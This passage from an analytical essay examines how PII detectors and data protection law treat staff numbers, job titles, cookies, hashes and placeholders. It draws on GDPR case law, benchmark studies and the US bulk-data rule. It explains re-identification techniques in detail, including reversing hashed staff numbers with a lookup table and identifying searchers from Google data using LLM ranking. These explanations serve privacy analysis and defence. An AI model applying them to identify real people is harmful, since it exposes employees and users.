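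Whether that mask is a mistake depends on whether one applies the label policy or the law. A project file number could count as an "other account identifier" under the policy if "account" is read loosely. In law, the answer depends on whether the number leads to a file about one client or to plans for a product launch, and the email seems to be about a launch.

OpenAI also tested 178 examples with misleading descriptions, on which recall was 0.687 and precision was 0.728. One example reads "This is a dice-roll sequence: 298212770451", but the number belongs to a customer's gift card. A careful human who saw only that sentence would not flag the number, because the information that makes it PII is elsewhere.

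Sometimes that fact is in the same document but far from the number, as in OpenAI's "marigold" test, where recall fell as the gap grew. Support threads often have the same kind of gap. An employee gives her staff number in the first message, and forty messages later a technician writes "48213 still can't log in". Nothing near the digits shows that they stand for a person.

Detectors also miss numbers transcribed from speech. Recall was 0.674 on test examples that spelled digits out as words, as in "two six eight". Transcripts of help desk calls are likely to contain staff numbers in that form.

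### Numbers mistaken for identifiers

Mathematics lessons contain many numbers but few identifiers, so they show clearly what happens when a detector relies on format. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of 1,000 sessions from an American tutoring platform, which had masked them with Presidio and its own rules before sharing them.

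The software had masked something in 4,648 of the 115,620 messages. In 3,015 of those (65%), at least one mask covered text that was not PII. In a pupil's division, probably "9351 / 7 = 1335.8571", the software had replaced the decimals with a marker for a US driving licence. In a conversion from radians to degrees, it had apparently masked the 180 in "180/pi" as a course number.

Passages dense with mathematics made up 36.6% of the corpus and contained 22.2% of the true PII, but 55.5% of the false masks. For the same amount of text, false masks were therefore about twice as common there as elsewhere. The software also missed 159 names. In simulated examples of this problem, Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

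The researchers built a benchmark, MathEd-PII, from the corpus and tested several detectors on it. Presidio had an F1 of 0.379. A language model scored 0.802 with a prompt explaining that the text came from mathematics tutoring, and 0.821 with a prompt that also accounted for which passages were dense with mathematics.

The jump from 0.379 to 0.802 reflects both a different kind of detector and a description of the setting, so it does not show how much the description alone contributed. The labels are also less certain than usual because the platform could not share the original text. Instead, a language model judged from the surrounding messages whether each mask was justified and filled in a plausible replacement. Three researchers checked its output on 100 transcripts and revised the instructions until they had fixed at least 95% of the problems found. Any remaining errors could favour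 language models that make similar judgements.

Company records are prone to the same failure. A maintenance log mixes staff numbers with part numbers, pressure readings and invoice totals. A rule loose enough to catch every staff number will probably catch some of the other numbers too, and an agent can't reorder a part if its number has been replaced with "[ACCOUNT_NUMBER]".

### One text, two holders

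Better recognition would fix many of these errors, but a company still couldn't use it to determine whether a correctly recognised code is personal data. This limit comes from what a detector receives as input.

Let L(x, h) be the legal status of text x for holder h, and let D(x) be the answer of a detector that reads only the text. Suppose x is one of the coded comments in *EDPS v SRB*, and suppose that Deloitte really had no way to identify the author:

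- L(x, SRB) = personal data
- L(x, Deloitte) = not personal data
- D(x) = the same answer for both

D(x) must then be wrong for one of them. If 70% of the copies of such records are held by organisations that can identify the people and the rest by organisations that cannot, the detector does best by always answering "personal data", which is right 70% of the time. More training cannot improve on that, because the text doesn't show whether the organisation holding it can identify the people.

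Detectors are not meant to decide whether an ID is personal data under the GDPR. OpenAI states that Privacy Filter is not "a legal determination system", and marking E-48213 as an account number does not settle its legal status. It would be unfair to fault the product for this, but a company is still wrong to take an empty result as proof that the data are anonymous, or a marked span as proof that they are not.

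In practice, the company could mark every code and treat all of them as personal data, which resembles the EDPB's simplified approach. This would be lawful, even though the company would sometimes apply the GDPR to data that fall outside it. But the company would still need a detector that finds every code, and it would lose the benefit of the Court's ruling, under which a research partner without the key may be free to use the records as anonymous data.

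### Describing the holder to the detector

The strongest reply is to give the detector the missing fact in a prompt, which could state that the text will go to a university team that does not have the staff list and cannot obtain it. The detector's answer then depends on a description c of the recipient as well as the text x, so D(x, c₁) can differ from D(x, c₂). A company with a simpler detector could achieve something similar by keeping a separate label list for each recipient.

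This answers the argument as stated, because a detector that receives a description of the holder no longer reads only the text. The mathematics study is also somewhat encouraging, because language models did well there when the prompt described the setting. But a model can check from a transcript whether it comes from a mathematics lesson, not whether a university team has a copy of the staff list.

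Someone therefore has to check whether the team can trace staff numbers to people. This depends on what the team already holds, what it could obtain by law or by hiring a specialist, and to whom it might pass the data. Once it is established that the team cannot trace the numbers, very little is left for the detector to determine. A pattern for "E, hyphen, five digits", with a different setting for each recipient, would work as well as a large model and cost much less.

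A large model would be more useful for the rest of the text. The ruling in *EDPS v SRB* requires that the recipient cannot identify people by other means, but a comment that mentions a dental practice in a small town may let the recipient do so. A model given a description of the recipient could flag such passages for a person to check, while a pattern that matches codes would miss them.

The description also has to include the duty the answer will be used for, because the same text can need different answers for different duties, even if everything about the recipient is known. The SRB had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone, because that duty depended on the SRB's position when it collected the comments. A prompt that described only Deloitte might lead a model to answer "not personal data", and the SRB would have been wrong to rely on that answer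 when it wrote its privacy notice.

A model with tools could look up some of these facts itself, for example by checking who has permission to open the staff directory, and might find more than a person would have written in the prompt. But it would also need access to the systems that make the codes traceable, which creates a separate risk for agents.

So the reply works in principle, but whoever writes the description has to do most of the legal work. That may be sensible for a company with a few regular recipients. It works badly if an agent can choose a new recipient mid-task, since nobody will have assessed that recipient in advance.

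### E-48213 and ticket 4829-1037

For the pharmacist's employer, E-48213 is personal data. The number stands for her, the message describes what she did, and the personnel department can look up her name. Keeping the staff list in a locked system would reduce the risk, but the number would still be personal data. The same is true for a model provider that handles the ticket as the employer's processor.

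An independent recipient is in a different position, and how much of the message it receives matters more than the staff number does:

| Who holds the data | Status of E-48213 and the ticket number |
|---|---|
| The employer | Personal data |
| A model provider acting as its processor | Personal data |
| An independent recipient with only the two numbers and no route to the employer's records | Probably anonymous |
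| An independent recipient with the whole message | Probably personal data, because the job, the site and the manager's name could lead to her |

The third row assumes that the recipient cannot use the numbers to treat her differently and is not reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can trace them.

Ticket 4829-1037 is personal data for the employer because the ticket system shows which employee opened it. The next ticket, 4829-1038, might come from a freezer that reports its own faults. If that record contains only a temperature and a serial number, and the company doesn't use it to assess anyone, it may not relate to a person at all. Both numbers have the same format, come from the same system and are held by the same company, so the number alone doesn't show whether a ticket is personal data.

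The employer can make a detector reliable for the staff number because it knows the format and has a staff list. It can write a pattern for the number and check each match against the list, which would exclude a pump part that happens to be called E-48213. A pattern for ticket numbers would find both 4829-1037 and 4829-1038, but the company would have to open the tickets to learn which of them concerns a person.

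## Employee attributes such as job title, site and shift

Company records describe employees mostly in ordinary words, such as "pharmacist", "Cork" and "nights", which have no fixed format for a pattern to match. The records contain three kinds of information about employees. Work contact details, such as a.byrne@example.com, let people reach an employee. Identifying facts, such as working nights as a pharmacist at Cork, help a reader work out who an unnamed employee is. Other facts describe someone the reader has already identified. Suppose Aoife Byrne replies to the ticket, saying that the pharmacist scored 2 out of 5 in her last performance review. The score doesn't identify anyone, but it is probably what the pharmacist would least like others to see.

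The same job title can help identify a person in one document and only describe them in another. "Pharmacist" helps identify the author of an unsigned complaint, but on a payslip that shows the employee's full name, it is only a description.

### Work information in European and Californian law

The GDPR's definition of personal data includes information about people at work. Recital 14 excludes the contact details of a company itself, so the GDPR covers a.byrne@example.com but normally not info@example.com. Even a shared mailbox can identify a person, however, if only one employee answers it. The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines treat a dataset as clearly not anonymous if it contains an individual's phone number or their work or private email address.

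Under the draft, almost any attribute can contribute to identification, including economic and behavioural ones, so identifying facts count. The attributes can also concern someone other than the person being identified. For example, "Her manager is Aoife Byrne" describes the pharmacist's manager, but a reader could use it to work out which team to search for the pharmacist.

The review score is personal data if someone can tell whose it is. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and a manager's rating is a similar assessment. The GDPR protects some facts about employees more strictly. Under Article 9, an employer that records someone's health or trade union membership needs a specific exemption as well as a legal basis. That rule would cover a note that the pharmacist was off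 sick, but not her review score.

California law has a similar result. The California Consumer Privacy Act protects "consumers", defined as residents of the state, which includes employees. Until 1 January 2023, exemptions kept most data about staff and business contacts out of most of the Act. Employees of covered businesses can now ask to see, correct or delete their data, with some exceptions. The Act lists "professional or employment-related information" as an example of personal information if it meets the linkability test.

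The Act also excludes some publicly available information, so a job title on a public LinkedIn profile may not count. The GDPR has no such exclusion.

### Job titles as a detector category

Privacy Filter mainly covers contact details, and its definitions fit work contacts poorly. Its private_email label is for addresses that people use for personal communication or that identify a private person. Aoife Byrne's company email address is not for personal communication, so it qualifies only if a manager at work counts as a private person, which the definition doesn't settle. OpenAI has trained an internal version with separate labels for public and private information, which distinguishes an official state residence from a private address. The GDPR doesn't require that distinction, because Byrne's email address is personal data whether it is public or private.

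The Nemotron-PII list has labels for occupation and employment status, which Privacy Filter's list lacks, but neither list has a label for shifts or review scores. A detector using either list would therefore leave "2 out of 5" readable, so the pharmacist is protected only if the rest of the text doesn't reveal who she is.

OpenMed's first detector with the Nemotron labels was much worse at finding job titles than at finding staff numbers. The figures below come from *privacy-filter-nemotron*, a copy of its model card that the user aria220 uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The test used 10,000 synthetic records that OpenMed had kept out of training.

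| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| employee_id | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| last_name | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| employment_status | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| city | 0.917 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| occupation | 0.799 | 0.667 | 0.727 |

Occupation has the lowest F1 of all the labels on the card. The detector missed one job title in three, and one in five of the occupation labels it applied was wrong. The card calls occupation and several other labels "fuzzier" than strict identifiers, which have a recognisable format.

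Format can't be the whole explanation, because employment status is also expressed in ordinary words and scores 0.964. Employment status is probably easier to detect because a few phrases, such as "full-time" and "retired", cover most cases, whereas there are thousands of job titles and many are also everyday words. "Cook", for example, can be a job, a surname or a verb.

How NVIDIA built Nemotron-PII may also contribute, because its labels cover only the values that software inserted. If the language model that wrote the surrounding text added the word "nurse", that word would probably have no label. Marking it would count as a false alarm, and training on many such texts would teach the detector to ignore jobs. Scores could be even lower on real staff records, since these results come from the same synthetic source as the training data.

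Even perfect scores would not show how many people share a job title.

### How many employees fit the description

Suppose the pharmacist's employer has 8,000 staff. One in 20 works at Cork, which is 400 people. One in 50 of those is a pharmacist, which leaves eight, and one in eight of the Cork pharmacists works nights:

8,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/8 = 1

The result is exact if the employer counted each share within the previous group, so that "one in eight" refers to pharmacists at Cork. Someone who has only company-wide shares must assume that the attributes are independent, meaning that pharmacists are as common at Cork as elsewhere and that a pharmacist there is as likely to work nights as any other employee.

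Jobs, sites and shifts often go together, so assuming they are independent can be badly wrong. If Cork has the company's main dispensary and one in ten of its staff is a pharmacist, 40 pharmacists work there and five of them work nights. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) give an example of the opposite error in *RAT-Bench*, a test of anonymisation tools. A 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one, because age, sex and job are not independent. They built their test texts from real US census records to capture such patterns.

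Company-wide shares also give only the expected number of employees who fit the description. The pharmacist certainly fits it, since she opened the ticket. If the attributes are independent, each of the other 7,999 employees has a 1 in 8,000 chance of fitting it too, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/8,000)^7,999, or about 37%. A reader who knew just the shares could not be sure that no one else fits, but the word "only" in the ticket confirms it.

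The next table shows how many people fit the facts that stay readable. It assumes that the facts are independent and that each one fits the same share of employees in a company ten times as large.

| Readable facts | 8,000 staff | 80,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cork | 400 | 4,000 |
| Cork, nights | 50 | 500 |
| Pharmacist, nights | 20 | 200 |
| Cork, pharmacist | 8 | 80 |
| Cork, pharmacist, nights | 1 | 10 |

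In the smaller company, masking any one of the three facts raises the number of people who fit from one to at least eight. In the larger company, ten people fit even if all three facts stay readable. Krčo and colleagues treat someone as re-identified if fewer than five people are estimated to share the remaining facts, in line with a common recommendation for releasing data. By that standard, no one in a group of eight or ten would be re-identified.

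The actual ticket would still be riskier than the table suggests. If a detector masks the job title, the text reads "the only night-shift [OCCUPATION] at the Cork site". Fifty people work nights there, but a colleague with the rota can rule out anyone who has the same job as another night worker. The colleague can also use "her" to rule out the men and the manager's name, if it stays readable, to rule out the other teams.

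### What a language model can infer after masking

Masking a job title doesn't necessarily hide the person's occupation. Earlier research reviewed in *AgentDoxx* (2026) found that language models can infer a writer's occupation, location and income from clues scattered through a text.

*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) measured how much of this information survives masking in 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 151 short synthetic online texts. Annotators listed every person in each text and recorded what a reader could infer about them in 15 categories. Occupation, employer and position accounted for 1,061 of the 3,350 facts in the judgments, almost a third.

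The researchers then masked or rewrote the texts with several methods and gave the results to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had to work out which people each text mentioned and guess the facts about them. A correct guess earned 1 point, a less precise one, such as California for Los Angeles, earned 0.5, and a wrong one earned nothing. The main score compares these points with the number of facts in the original:

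Protection = 1 − points for recovered facts / facts in the original

If a text originally revealed nine facts and the model earned 3.5 points, the protection is 1 − 3.5/9 = 0.61.

The table shows three results for the judgments. The first is from a small detector trained to mark spans, and the other two are from DeID-GPT, which prompts a large language model with instructions on what to redact. Usefulness is the average of scores for readability, preserved meaning and overlap with the original wording.

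| Method | Direct identifiers fully masked | Protection | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer detector | 99.7% | 0.330 | 0.874 |
| DeID-GPT with Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0.396 | 0.961 |
| DeID-GPT with GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.674 | 0.754 |

The Longformer detector masked nearly every direct identifier and 92.3% of quasi-identifiers, but Claude still recovered about two-thirds of the facts from the masked text. Oh and colleagues found that masking tools removed words such as "lawyer" but left phrases such as "representing the applicant", which reveal the person's profession and, indirectly, their education. Similarly, a company ticket could still reveal someone's job if a tool masked "pharmacist" but left "she was locking the morphine cabinet".

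Codes leave fewer clues in the surrounding text, since the rest of a message is unlikely to reveal a phone number's digits once they are removed. In the online texts, most methods fully protected phone numbers, email addresses and ID numbers, but protected names, jobs and other free-text facts less well.

The protection score of 0.33 is based on recovered facts, all weighted equally, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the people were identifiable. Sex made up 392 of the 3,350 facts in the judgments, and "he" or "she" reveals it. The court had also published the judgments, so Claude may have recognised some of them. Recovered facts still matter, because in the group-size calculation a reader who infers the masked job can shrink the group from 50 people back to one.

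Protecting one person can also leave others exposed. One method repeatedly rewrote each judgment to stop a model from guessing facts about the applicant. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting, protection was 0.472 for the applicant but 0.362 across everyone in the text. A company that edited a complaint to protect its author could similarly leave the manager or a witness exposed.

### Re-identifying people in Google search data

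*Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) also tried to identify people by name from Google search data. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines after anonymising any personal data. The European Commission set out the anonymisation method in July 2026, and the paper tested it on real searches from March to August 2026.

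The Commission's method removes user IDs and exact times, but keeps the search text, the day, the region, the language and the type of device. It then applies three main rules:

- Each name, address, number or other word in the search must appear on a list of items that at least 50 signed-in users have searched for.
- The search must not be longer than 95% of the distinct searches in its language in 2025. For English, the limit is 58 characters.
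- At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the combination of region, language and device type. If too few do, the region becomes the whole country.

The first rule checks each item separately, much as a detector labels one span at a time. A search can therefore pass because every word in it is common, even if nobody else has typed that combination. In the Irish data, 17.9% of the roughly 4.87 billion records had a search text that appeared only once. Adding the region, language and device type raised the share of unique records to 24.3%, and adding the day raised it to 43.8%. Combining site, job and shift singles out more people in the same way.

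A unique record doesn't necessarily reveal who made the search, so the researchers looked for people who had named themselves. In the Spanish data, they found 421,314 unique searches containing phrases equivalent to "my name". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked these by how rare the names were, giving priority to searches that mentioned a place. The researchers checked the top 100 against public web pages and identified about a dozen people. A narrower search for questions about numerology produced 594 records, and they identified five people from the top 15. The ranking experiments cost less than $50 in total.

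Information about work often completed the match between a search and a person. One woman typed her full name and that she had suffered mistreatment. The researchers found a lawyer with that name registered in the capital of the province the search came from. Other matches came from LinkedIn profiles, a list of public health staff and company records.

The exercise is strong evidence that common items can combine to identify someone, but weaker evidence about job titles. Most of the Spanish cases began with a full name that Google's detector had missed, and the region then helped to distinguish between people with that name. The region served the same purpose as "Cork" in the ticket. No case shows that a job, a site and a shift were enough by themselves to identify someone.

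The success rates are also not typical of the data, because the researchers chose the most promising records to check. A single match online doesn't prove that only one person in a province has a given name. Alphabet provided the data and paid the expenses. The Commission had rejected Alphabet's proposal, which would have removed more searches or replaced them with similar common ones. But these limits don't invalidate the identifications. The Commission acknowledged that Alphabet's earlier tests had re-identified people, but said this had not happened "at scale". The EDPB's draft, however, requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone in the dataset.

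### The case for leaving roles and sites readable

Masking every role, site and shift would make a lot of business text less useful. "Night cover at Cork is two pharmacists short" would become "[SHIFT] cover at [SITE] is two [OCCUPATION] short", which wouldn't help anyone arrange the rota. The masking would also protect nobody, since the original doesn't describe an individual. Most such facts don't identify anyone by themselves. In the example company, 400 people work at Cork and 1,000 work nights.

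The test results give this view some support. In the study of court judgments, switching DeID-GPT from Llama to GPT-4.1 raised protection from 0.396 to 0.674 but lowered usefulness from 0.961 to 0.754. Among the tools that Krčo and colleagues tested, Microsoft's Azure service reduced re-identification most but often removed too much text. *SurrogateShield* (2026) makes a similar point about places. It describes a tool that replaces personal details before a prompt reaches a language model. If someone asks for a nearby restaurant and the tool substitutes another city, the answer is useless, so for such requests the tool moves the location by only a fraction of a city block.

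False alarms also add up when most text is harmless. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of ordinary text, so it compares them with each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of a sample of real chatbot conversations. An occupation label is especially likely to cause false alarms because workplace messages often mention jobs.

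The GDPR requires a company to limit personal data to what the purpose needs, not to mask all of it. A company arranging night cover needs the job, site and shift. Removing these details would not make the records anonymous for an employer that can look up who wrote each ticket.

This argument is convincing for single facts but not for combinations. A switch that turns the occupation label on or off can't distinguish a job title on its own from one combined with other details. *SurrogateShield* comes closer by checking for ten risky combinations, such as postcode, date of birth and gender. But a fixed list can't show how many pharmacists work nights at one site.

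A company could often make a fact less precise instead of removing it. Sánchez and colleagues suggest doing this for searches. They also suggest removing only the words that make a search unique. If one in ten people at Cork works in a health role and one in eight of those works nights, "a night-shift health worker at Cork" describes five people instead of one. The company would also have to delete "only", but readers could still tell what kind of work the ticket concerns.

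Which view is right for a dataset depends mainly on the smallest group of people who share the readable facts. An employer can count those groups from its staff list, treating facts that a reader could infer from the rest of the text as readable too. The choice also depends on who will read the records. The EDPB lists colleagues among the people who may hold the extra information needed to identify someone, and a colleague who knows the rota needs fewer clues than a stranger. The company must also consider what the reader would learn about the person and whether the task needs the identifying facts.

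Whether the example company should mask these attributes depends on the dataset. Suppose it wants an outside analyst to count password resets by site. If the records contain only the site and the date, and hundreds of staff at every site request resets, masking the site would make the count impossible and protect almost nobody. Suppose instead that the analyst receives exit interviews that give each person's job, site and shift alongside complaints about managers. Some combinations will fit only one person, and the complaints could harm that person if a manager saw them. An analysis of why people leave can probably do without the shift. The company should therefore remove or broaden some of these facts, and have someone read the free text for phrases such as "the only woman on the team".

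## Device codes, cookies, hashes and placeholders that link records

The group sizes in the pharmacist's example depend on the reader already knowing that the job, the site and the shift belong to one person. If those facts are in separate records, a linkable code can connect them without describing anybody. Suppose the Wi-Fi log at Cork shows device 7f3a-c2e9 online at 3 a.m., the web filter shows it opening a page about redundancy pay, and the print server shows it printing a CV with a name in the file title. If only one person uses the device, the name in the print log also applies to the other two records.

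### Recognising people by cookie or fingerprint

Recital 30 of the GDPR covers online identifiers from devices, apps and network protocols, such as IP addresses, cookie identifiers and radio-frequency tags, that may be associated with a person. These identifiers can leave traces that, combined with other information, may be used to profile and identify people. The recital's wording is "may", so it does not make every cookie personal data.

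A cookie is a small text file that a website stores on a visitor's computer. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2016), in *Singling out people without knowing their names*, contrasts two kinds. One holds only "FR", for a visitor who wants the site in French, and is the same on many computers. The other holds a long code unique to one computer. If an advertising network places adverts on a newspaper's site and a gossip site, it can read its own cookie on both and recognise the same browser. Networks also match their codes with those of other companies, and researchers found that Google's DoubleClick matched codes with more than 125 companies.

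A website can recognise a browser without a cookie by combining the browser version, operating system, screen resolution and time zone into a "fingerprint". This combination is often unique, even though each setting is common. In one of the EDPB's examples, several websites send the same advertising firm a list of the pages each visitor opened and a pseudonym computed from the visitor's fingerprint, but no names, IP addresses or email addresses. The firm uses the pseudonym to connect visits to different sites, build a profile and choose which adverts to show.

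The EDPB concludes that the fingerprint and the pseudonym both identify the visitor to the websites and to the advertising firm. The firm never deals with the visitor directly, but it can still treat them differently from everyone else.

### Whether singling someone out identifies them

Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that advertising companies collect data without names to reach individuals, and so rejects their long-standing claim that such data falls outside data protection law. A cookie is often more useful to them than a name, because many people can share a name and a name doesn't tell an advertiser which browser to send an advert to.

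People can suffer harm without anyone learning their names. Zuiderveen Borgesius found companies that sorted nameless profiles into groups such as "disabled/handicapped". A company could use such a group to decide who sees adverts for jobs or cheaper loans. People who expect tracking may also avoid reading about illness or politics.

A leaked advertising profile does less damage if its code is tied to no known person, as Zuiderveen Borgesius accepts, because a reader learns that somebody visited an embarrassing website but not who. This partly supports the view that such codes do little harm. But the missing name only protects people from readers who don't know them. The advertiser can still treat the visitor worse, and the protection against readers ends as soon as the visitor logs in somewhere and one company adds a name to the code.

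Another concern is that if a distinguishing code is enough to make data personal, almost everything will become personal data and regulators will have more cases than they can pursue. Zuiderveen Borgesius grants that this concern has some merit, but compares data protection law to environmental law, which is worth having even though nobody can catch every polluter. The comparison addresses the concern about enforcement, but is less useful to a company that wants to know whether its own log files are covered.

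Suppose an advertising network finds that 0.2% of people who visit cycling websites click on adverts for bikes, compared with 0.1% of people in general. That statistic is not personal data, because it concerns no particular person. It becomes part of someone's personal data when the network recognises their cookie, looks up the cycling sites they have visited and shows them an advert for a bike.

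The harder case is a holder that can tell people apart but can't reach them, such as Deloitte with the SRB's coded comments. The EDPB's draft is ambiguous about this case. Its summary requires that the holder can distinguish someone "in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently", which reads like an extra condition. The main text presents different treatment as a consequence of distinguishing people. The summary fits the judgment in *EDPS v SRB* better.

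### The American rule on bulk data

The United States regulates device and advertising codes for national security reasons. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) prohibits or restricts deals that would give access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to companies and people connected to them. The full rule has applied since October 2025, according to White & Case (2026).

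The rule lists eight kinds of identifier: government ID numbers, financial account numbers, device identifiers, names and contact data, advertising identifiers, login data, network identifiers such as IP addresses and cookies, and call records. A listed identifier counts only when it appears with another listed identifier, or with other data in the deal that connects it to a listed identifier or to sensitive data such as health records. The rule's size threshold for these combinations is more than 100,000 people, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

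The table applies the definition to some combinations, most of them from the rule's own examples.

| Data in the deal | Does the combination count? |
|---|---|
| Hardware addresses of devices, alone | No |
| Names next to hardware addresses | Yes |
| Names in one file and hardware addresses in another, with employee numbers in both | Yes, if the recipients are the same or related |
| Names next to street addresses | No, because both are contact data |
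| Advertising identifiers next to IP addresses | Yes |

In the third row, the employee number links each name to a device, although employee numbers are not among the list's examples. A program that checked each file separately against the list would find only names in one and only hardware addresses in the other. Neither file would count on its own, so the program would miss the combination.

The rule is narrower than the GDPR in that it doesn't cover a list of hardware addresses even if the recipient could get the matching names from an unrelated company. Under the GDPR, such a list can be personal data if the recipient is reasonably likely to use that company's data, as with the internet provider's records in *Breyer*.

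In another respect the rule is stricter than the GDPR as the CJEU read it in *EDPS v SRB*. The Department of Justice refused to exempt pseudonymised or even anonymised data, arguing that a hostile government could still use large collections of it to identify people. It also refused to exempt advertising identifiers that appear only with IP addresses or contact data. It argued that these identifiers could help someone link debt collection records to a database of people who habitually visit gambling sites.

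These definitions appear to be unchanged. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page lists one amendment, from April 2025. That amendment, the department's *Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, only corrects a cross-reference. The eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* still listed the sections on linked data and listed identifiers in July 2026.

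### How detectors label these codes

The Nemotron label list covers these codes fairly well. As OpenMed reproduces it, the list has labels for cookies, device identifiers, hardware addresses, and IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, but none for hashes.

Privacy Filter has no category for cookies or device codes, and it labels private IP addresses as private_url, the label it also uses for web addresses. The filter's high score on PII-Masking-300k doesn't show whether it can tell private IP addresses from public ones, because OpenAI converted every IP address label in that dataset to private_url.

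A random-looking code that is not an IP address may end up in the "secret" category, which covers passwords and the keys programs use to log in. OpenAI warns that the filter may mask harmless hashes and other random-looking strings that resemble secrets, and that it may miss real secrets whose format is new or used by only one project.

"Harmless" here means that nobody can log in with the string. A hash of an employee's email address is harmless, so masking it as a secret would count as a false alarm. But if the hash repeats across tickets, masking it would also accidentally remove a link between those records.

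### One code compared with a repeated code

A single random-looking string gives a text classifier very little information. Suppose one system creates a new eight-character hexadecimal code for every event, while another creates one for each device and uses it for years. Either system could produce 7f3a-c2e9. The word "device" before the code helps a detector choose a label, but it doesn't show whether the code appears again.

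A second appearance is much stronger evidence. There are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes of this kind. In 10,000 records that each have a new random code, the expected number of matching pairs is

(10,000 × 9,999 / 2) / 16⁸ ≈ 0.012

Among 10,000 random codes of eight hexadecimal digits, there is only about a 1% chance that any two match by coincidence. If a code such as 7f3a-c2e9 appears in two of 10,000 records, those two records almost certainly have the same source.

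A detector that handles one ticket at a time can't tell that a value also appears in another ticket. Privacy Filter also can't connect two appearances in one long document if they are more than 1,024 tokens apart. A larger model would not help if it also received the tickets separately, but a short program that counts how often each value occurs in the whole table would find the repeats in seconds.

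A code that appears 4,000 times may stand for a laptop, a server or a software version, and the count does not show which. The company can narrow this down by counting how many different staff numbers appear next to each code. A code that always appears with the same staff number probably belongs to one person's device, while one that appears with thirty probably belongs to a shared machine.

### Reversing the hash of a staff number

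Companies often replace an identifier with a hash because nobody can run a good hash function backwards to recover the input. With staff numbers, nobody needs to. If every number consists of "E-" and five digits, there are only 10⁵ = 100,000 possible inputs, from E-00000 to E-99999. Anyone who knows the format and the hash function can recover a staff number in three steps:

1. Write out all 100,000 possible numbers.
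2. Hash each one and store the result next to the number.
3. Find the hash from the ticket in this table and read off the number.

An ordinary laptop can build a table of every possible staff number and its hash in under a second. A longer hash doesn't help, because the attacker only has to try this company's 100,000 possible staff numbers, even though the widely used function SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Adding fixed text to each number before hashing doesn't help either if the attacker knows the text, because they can add it too.

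A plain hash of E-48213 therefore protects the pharmacist no better than the bare number. The EDPB's draft lists data with easily reversed pseudonyms among the simple cases that are clearly not anonymous.

Hashed email addresses have a similar weakness. Nobody can write out every possible address, but someone with a staff directory can hash each address in it and look for matches in the data. Even without the directory, someone who knows that the company's addresses use an initial and a surname can guess a.byrne@example.com and check for its hash.

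A keyed hash function such as HMAC prevents this by computing the code from both the staff number and a long, random secret key. An outsider without the key can list all 100,000 staff numbers but can't match them to their codes. With a 128-bit key, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys to try. The company can use its key to rebuild the table at any time, so the key serves as a lookup table and needs the same separate storage.

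The company also has to restrict who can use the hashing function. An agent that can submit any staff number and read the result can submit all 100,000 and build the table without seeing the key.

Even with a perfectly protected key, equal inputs still give equal outputs:

If x₁ = x₂, then H(key, x₁) = H(key, x₂)

Suppose an outside researcher receives 5,000 help desk tickets with keyed hashes in place of staff numbers, and 14 of them have the same code. The researcher can't recover the staff number, E-48213, from the code but knows that one employee opened all 14. If a detector misses the phrase "the only night-shift pharmacist at the Cork site" in one of those tickets, anyone who can identify her from it can also identify her as the person who opened the other 13.

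The company can limit this by changing the key. If it uses a different key for each recipient, two recipients can't match their copies by comparing codes. If it changes the key every month, the 14 tickets split into smaller groups, but the researcher can no longer tell whether an employee who had trouble in March had the same trouble in April. Giving every ticket a new random code removes the link completely, but then the researcher can't count repeat problems at all.

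### What numbered placeholders reveal

Masking raises the same choice, because a placeholder can also repeat. Take an invented message: "Aoife Byrne asked Mark Daly to cover Friday night. Daly refused." With a plain placeholder it becomes:

> [PERSON] asked [PERSON] to cover Friday night. [PERSON] refused.

Privacy Filter's standard output replaces every person's name with the same [PRIVATE_PERSON], so the reader can't tell people apart from the placeholders. Another mode replaces every detected span with the same "redacted" label, so the reader also can't tell whether the missing text was a name or a phone number.

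With numbers, the message is easier to follow:

> [PERSON_1] asked [PERSON_2] to cover Friday night. [PERSON_2] refused.

What else the numbers reveal depends on whether the software starts again in each document or keeps one list for all of them.

| Placeholder | Same person within a document | Same person in different documents |
|---|---|---|
| [PERSON] | not shown | not shown |
| [PERSON_1], numbered afresh in each document | shown | not shown |
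| [PERSON_1], with one list for all documents | shown | shown |

If the software keeps one list of names for all the documents, [PERSON_1] is a pseudonymous ID. It works much like a keyed hash, with the list in place of the key. Anyone who obtains the list can restore every name, but even without it, a reader can still collect everything the documents contain about [PERSON_1].

Suppose one document from the pharmacist's employer, which has 8,000 staff, mentions that [PERSON_1] works at Cork, another that [PERSON_1] works nights and a third that [PERSON_1] is a pharmacist. Separately, these facts fit 400, 1,000 and 160 employees. If the number refers to the same person in all three documents, a reader can combine the facts and, on the earlier assumptions, narrow them to one employee. If the software restarts the numbering in each document, the reader has no reason to think that the three facts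 describe the same person.

When numbering restarts in each document, the first person in each becomes [PERSON_1], so a set of forty tickets can use that label for up to forty different people. An agent that treats them as one person could attribute one employee's complaint to another. Adding the ticket number to the placeholder, as in [PERSON_1_TICKET_1037], would avoid this confusion without linking the tickets. The choice of placeholder can also affect how well an agent completes its task.

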